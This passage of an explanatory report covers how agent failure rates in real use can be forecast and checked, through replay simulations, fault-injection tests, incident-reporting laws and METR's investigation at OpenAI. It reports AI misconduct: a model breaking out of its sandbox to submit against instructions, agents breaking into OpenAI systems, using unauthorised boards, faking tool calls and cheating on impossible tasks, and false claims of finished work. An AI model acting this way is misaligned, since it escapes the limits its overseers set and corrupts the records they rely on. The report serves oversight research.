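A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the shared opening and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

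This shows that simulated tools can look realistic to GPT-5.4, but not that they behave correctly. A simulated order lookup could return a believable but wrong price. The team tuned both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds, but a stronger judge might still tell simulated from real. In a more useful check, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own runs and got misbehaviour rates roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 pointed to more misbehaviour in most categories. The paper does not compare them with what GPT-5.5 later did, so the method's forecasts have been checked only for chat.

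### Why replayed tool faults matter

Because the simulator has access to the original run, it can also reproduce faults that occurred in it, such as a brief service outage. Williams and colleagues think this may be important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Reproducing faults matters even more for perturbation tests, where the tester has to choose the fault rate, because faults in a replay occur at their real frequency and in their real circumstances.

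Suppose the refund shop replays 10,000 stored runs with a new agent, and 200 of them contained a timeout. If the new agent fails in 30 of those 200, its failure rate after a timeout is 15%, and these failures make up 0.3% of all runs. The shop could replay the same 200 runs with the timeout removed. If 10 still fail, the timeouts account for about 20 of the 30 failures. The comparison is fair even if timeouts cluster in long or difficult runs, because each run is its own control. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although the parts needed for it exist.

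Replays work less well when the new agent acts differently from the old one. If the old agent looked up an order once and the new one looks it up three times, the log doesn't show how the second and third calls would have gone. A replay also repeats silent faults, such as the $30 price for the lamp, without revealing them.

Long-running agents may diverge the most from the recorded conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one task, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to keep it offline, and then made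 the submission. A replay could forecast such behaviour only if it ran for long enough and the simulated sandbox had a similar vulnerability.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards, and tested them by replaying a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. But OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the original action, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

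### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Williams and colleagues tested how well outsiders could forecast failure rates by repeating the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two GPT-5 models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, only slightly better than chance.

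Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the effect of hiding this reasoning from the grader, using five OpenAI models. The average error for the nine non-content categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because the grader could no longer see what the model was unsure about.

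Replaying WildChat conversations can also expose faults peculiar to one model. When GPT-5.1 continued these chats, calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use, although no model in the original chats had done it. So an outside group with API access and a grader could estimate how common a chat failure is to within about a factor of three, and could compare companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies this way. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. They aren't sure why, but suggest that both methods may mostly detect ordinary failures such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that a judge built by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models.

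WildChat is a poor substitute for data on agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work is done, and report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That seems inconsistent with the average error of 3.6 they give for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so they probably averaged in different ways. The agent-related forecasts were also significantly worse in their main statistical test. They call for public collections of agent runs that companies would check against their private data. Outsiders can't replay anything like the refund agent's work until somebody builds such a collection for customer service.

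### What the comparison cannot reveal

The same graders produce the forecast and the field rate, so the two can agree and both be wrong. If 1,000 of every 100,000 replies contain a lie about the model's tools and the grader detects a fifth of them, the forecast and the field rate will both be near 200 per 100,000. Their agreement shows that the simulation reproduces the conditions in which the grader flags a reply. Checking the grader requires separate evidence, such as human review or payment records. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

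Some graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. The fabricated-facts grader, for instance, looks for claims that the model treats as untrue in its reasoning. If a future model reasons less openly, the forecast and the measured field rate could both fall even if the behaviour stays as common as before. Each grader judges only the final reply, so it could miss harm that builds up over many steps.

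The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none, and the team concluded that no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least 10 times. The only evidence for this is a retrospective test in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

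Replaying conversations can't reliably measure how often very rare failures happen. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but this helps only if somebody can guess which conversations are risky. OpenAI still relies on deliberately difficult tests for rare and severe failures.

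### Perturbation scores and field failures

No published study appears to have compared agents' scores on perturbation tests with the same agents' failure rates in real use. The closest attempts make the tests resemble real use but don't check the results against field data.

For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 public GitHub threads about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They used a language model to sort the threads, and about 14,800 described failures. They then injected faults in roughly the same proportions as those failures: 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed outputs, and 10% delays or missing responses. Under these faults, the average task score of two open models running in three agent frameworks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger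 model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

This calibrates the mix of faults but not how often they occur. In the experiment, 88% of the runs with fault injection had at least one fault, presumably far more than in ordinary use. The mix is also skewed because people file reports about faults that persist. Permanent faults make up 91% of the injected profile, and brief ones are almost absent. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call it a stress profile. They built the agents for the experiment, so there is no field record to compare with the scores.

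Their data show another difficulty with the comparison. Agents in one framework encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, largely because they made more tool calls, while agents in the other two encountered about 2. Two agents in the same shop could also encounter very different numbers of faults. Even the same fault can be easier to catch in one run than in another because, as He and colleagues point out, an agent's lookups determine whether it sees contrary evidence in time.

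Other tests resemble field use less closely. *ReliabilityBench* describes its conditions as production-like but sets its own fault rates, from 5 to 10% of tool calls in the light setting to 25 to 30% in the heavy one. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupts information at four points in an agent's work on two benchmarks and leaves broader deployment scenarios to future research.

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen in its long-running model into new tests, and says that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. It gives no figures. It also added a monitoring system at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to what the tests measured.

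Few organisations have both the test scores and the logs needed for the missing study. OpenAI's results are a reason not to assume a strong relationship between test scores and field failure rates. Its hard prompts came from real conversations with its own models, yet they correctly predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 large changes.

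## Reporting duties and outside access to logs

A study that compares an agent's test scores with its failures in use needs data on which of that agent's runs failed, how many runs there were, the conditions they ran under, and how they ended. Companies hold most of this information and publish little of it. The law now requires some of them to report certain AI incidents, and a few have let outsiders read their logs.

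### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident as a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

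The duty falls on the system's provider, which in the Act means whoever develops the system and puts it into use. A business that builds its own agent on another company's model can therefore be a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the deadline runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a failure that neither notices does not trigger it.

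In July 2026, the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and the rules for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the article's reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so as of December 2026 the duty seems to cover no systems. Even after the new dates, most systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

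The second duty is already in force. It applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. *Art 55* requires their developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines ranging from two to 15 days, and its reportable incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model. Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

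California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), these include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar threshold but a shorter reporting deadline.

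| Duty | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient and publicity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office if one company built both model and system; no routine publication | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
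| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office; confidential | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic risk, in defined circumstances | 15 days; 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public records requests | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, which will publish annual reports | Starts in January 2027 |

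### Failures below every threshold

The refund agent's mistakes trigger none of these duties. Customer refunds are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and losing $18 is not serious harm to property. In California, the shop has no duty to report because it didn't develop the model. For the model's developer, it would take about 56 million such errors to reach the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law covers only specific types of catastrophic risk, so even that much damage might not count.

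Most agent failures, such as claiming to have finished work that wasn't done or writing code with a security hole, also normally trigger no report unless something far worse follows. The deletion of a production database by an agent on Replit comes closer to requiring one, because the EU's reporting duty for powerful models covers serious harm to property. Whether the loss of one company's database counts as serious harm is open to interpretation.

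Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have to be reported under California's SB 53. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met these two conditions.

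In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. They want the guidance to cover harm that builds up over many occurrences, and to give users and researchers a way to file reports. The guidance might then cover a fault that underpaid thousands of people, if the total harm was serious enough.

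Lower thresholds alone would do little for validation, because the reports don't have to include the information it needs. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the model's version or the number of successful runs under the same conditions. More reports would therefore add failures without the total number of runs needed to calculate a failure rate.

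Outside researchers also can't see the reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that California will share them with legislators and the governor, and that companies may redact what they consider trade secrets. From 2027, the state will publish a report on the incidents reported to it. In the EU, Article 55 requires authorities to treat the information they receive as confidential (SpringLex).

The EU's July amendments, published by EUR-Lex, give the AI Office stronger powers over companies that build both a model and the system that runs on it. The Office can order access to the system and require the company to keep relevant data. This could stop a company from deleting its logs after 30 days, but it can't recover conversations that nobody stored. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it couldn't simply pass the logs to researchers.

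A duty to monitor performance could be more useful than a duty to report disasters. Providers of high-risk systems will have to follow a plan for monitoring them after release, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for that plan. If the template required providers to record the number of runs and the results of random checks, the monitoring would produce failure rates for those systems, though not for the refund agent, which the duty would not cover.

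### What aviation and road safety can teach

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report near misses and mistakes, including their own. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, the regulator does not use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days.

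A similar system for agents could collect reports of failures that the incident laws don't cover. For example, a clerk who stopped an agent from refunding $4,800 for a $48 lamp could describe how it happened without naming the shop, and a tester could turn the report into a new scenario.

NASA warns against using the number of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to judge how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, some groups know the system better than others, and nobody verifies most of the accounts. The protection offered to people who report probably skews the reports too, because a pilot gains most from reporting a mistake that the regulator may already know about. The counts show only that at least that many events took place.

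Aviation authorities have good figures on the number of flights but don't know how many incidents go unreported. A confidential reporting system for agents would have the same weakness even if every deployer published its number of runs.

US rules on automated vehicles give companies less choice about what to report. Since 2021, the road safety regulator has required them to report crashes involving these vehicles, including many minor ones, and it publishes the data. The reports do not include the distance driven, but some companies, such as Waymo, publish their mileage separately. Anyone can then calculate those companies' crashes per million miles, which is why Santoro treats automated vehicles as an exception to the missing-denominator problem.

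Comparing the result with figures for human drivers is harder, because most of those figures come from police reports. The regulator estimates that drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injury. If robot cars and human drivers crashed equally often, and the robot-car company reported every crash, its property-damage rate would look 2.5 times as high as the human one (1 / 0.4), and its injury rate about 1.5 times as high (1 / 0.68).

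When researchers compare the crash rates of robot cars and human drivers, they can correct for unreported crashes or count only severe ones, which are more likely to be recorded for both. They also have to compare driving on similar roads, since robot cars do most of their driving in a few cities. Researchers need to make the same kind of correction to complaints about an agent before comparing them with its test results.

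### What METR saw at OpenAI

Outsiders can learn far more from logs than from an incident report, if they are allowed to read them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models.

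OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. The first transcripts, about 285, came from a keyword search for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers noted the limits of this selection, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and shared 1,196 transcripts. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff members.

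To test how complete this collection was, the researchers then drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the collection included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Such a check requires two separate records of the same events.

The outside researchers investigating the incident had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a highly capable, internal-only research model. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

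OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later stages of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The team had also agreed not to assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well the safeguards worked.

Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none included timestamps for individual actions. In roughly 7% of transcripts, agents had faked some tool calls, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments with faking, but they can't rule out tampering that left no trace. Most methods for finding failures in logs rely on the recorded commands being real.

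The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers corrected the errors they noticed but expect that others remain.

The biggest gap for comparison with test results is in the data on exposures, meaning all the agents that could have used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts cover only the roughly 1,200 that used the board. The share that joined would be 6% if there were 20,000 agents in total, but only 1.5% if there were 80,000.

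Selection bias also affects evidence about the conditions that lead agents to cheat. Many of the agents that joined the board had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets are thought to be impossible. To find out how much an impossible task raises the chance of cheating, researchers would need to know how many agents with such tasks stayed away from the board. They could estimate this from a random sample of all the runs, but not from more board transcripts, which cover only the agents that joined.

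OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they point out.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wants companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggests legislation if companies refuse. METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs also goes beyond what it received. The list includes the ability to run every model involved and search the training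 data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside the company. This could solve the sampling problem, because these evaluators can pick runs at random before anyone knows which ones failed. They could also compare the logs with the company's own test scores for the same model.

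How much this helps will depend on what the evaluators can see and publish. They would need access to customers' traffic as well as internal tests, and permission to publish disappointing results. They would also need deployers' records to check whether actions such as refunds went through correctly.

### The dispute over wider disclosure

The main argument for disclosure is that people who buy or rely on agents currently have to take test results on trust. A deployer can learn from its own failures but can't tell whether they are typical, and a tester can't learn from them at all. Voluntary disclosure has not worked well, because many companies wait a long time to disclose an incident and often provide little detail.

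A deployer can compile the counts needed for a failure rate without releasing any text, which addresses the most obvious objection, privacy. If outsiders' questions require the text, a company can run the analysis itself, as Anthropic did in its pilot. This protects customers better than sharing the text, but outsiders then have to trust the company's labels.

Security justifies withholding details of some failures more than others. An account of how an agent escaped its sandbox could help somebody repeat the attack, while a count of runs in which the payment service timed out gives an attacker very little. Companies could publish ordinary failure counts promptly and delay details of exploitable weaknesses until they have fixed them, as is already common with software vulnerabilities.

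Companies also worry that customers will use their reports against them in court. According to the law firm act legal, reporting an incident under the EU's duty for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing. Stronger legal protection would encourage more honest reports but could make it harder for injured people to get compensation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers a possible compromise, because it protects people who report mistakes but not those involved in accidents. A law could similarly protect a shop's audit results while still letting the underpaid customer claim her $18.

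The reporting duty would be harder for small deployers to meet. Reading 500 traces at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, which a large retailer can manage but a shop with two employees cannot. The duty could apply only above a certain number of runs, but that would leave out small businesses, whose agents may fail more often because nobody has time to check them.

The hardest objection to reporting duties is that honest reporting can make a company look worse than one that checks less carefully. Suppose two shops each handle 10,000 refunds and get 100 wrong. One audits its traces and reports a failure rate of 1%. The other counts only the four complaints it received and reports 0.04%. The second shop looks more reliable because its reported rate is 25 times lower, which gives the first a good reason to stop auditing.

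If every company had to report failures, staying silent would no longer be an advantage, but companies that looked less carefully would still have fewer failures to report. The reports therefore need to show how each company looked, so that readers don't compare failures found in audits with those found through complaints. Outside investigators also face pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

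### The smallest useful record

A record can be short and still allow validation. It has to identify the agent's exact model, instructions, tools and permissions, because a change to any of them can change the failure rate. It also has to give the number of runs under each condition, the outcomes according to a stated definition of failure, and the method used to find the failures.

A quarterly record for version 3.2 of the refund agent might look like this, with invented figures. A failure means the agent sent the wrong amount, or no money, without alerting anyone.

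| Condition | Runs | Runs checked | Failures found | How the shop found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service timed out | 200 | 200 | 12 | Compared every refund with the payment records |
| Order lookup returned a wrong price | 40 | 40 | 16 | Compared every price with the original receipt |
| Neither | 9,760 | 500, chosen at random | 3 | A clerk read the traces and checked the payments |

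The second row gives the number of exposures, which is the hardest number to get from traces alone. Comparing each price with the receipt lets us count both exposures and failures, but only if the receipts are correct and separate from the database that the lookup uses.

The agent passed on 16 of the 40 wrong prices, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 57%. This result would be consistent with a laboratory test that had predicted 30%, 40% or 50%, but not with one that had predicted 10%. If the agent kept passing on 40% of wrong prices, the shop would need about 100 of them to rule out predictions of 30% and 50%.

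The last row adds an estimated 59 failures among the runs with neither problem, since 3 in 500 is 0.6%. That brings the total to about 87 failures in 10,000 runs. But an estimate based on three failures is weak, and the true total could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 200.

Privacy rules may restrict even a record this small. A minimum group size of 50 would suppress the row with 40 wrong prices, the most informative one. If the agent's version stayed the same, the shop could wait until it had several quarters of data. It could also pool its counts with other shops that run the same agent, or share the row in confidence with the people who test the agent. Those testers would have to use the same version, wrong prices of a similar size, and the shop's definition of failure.
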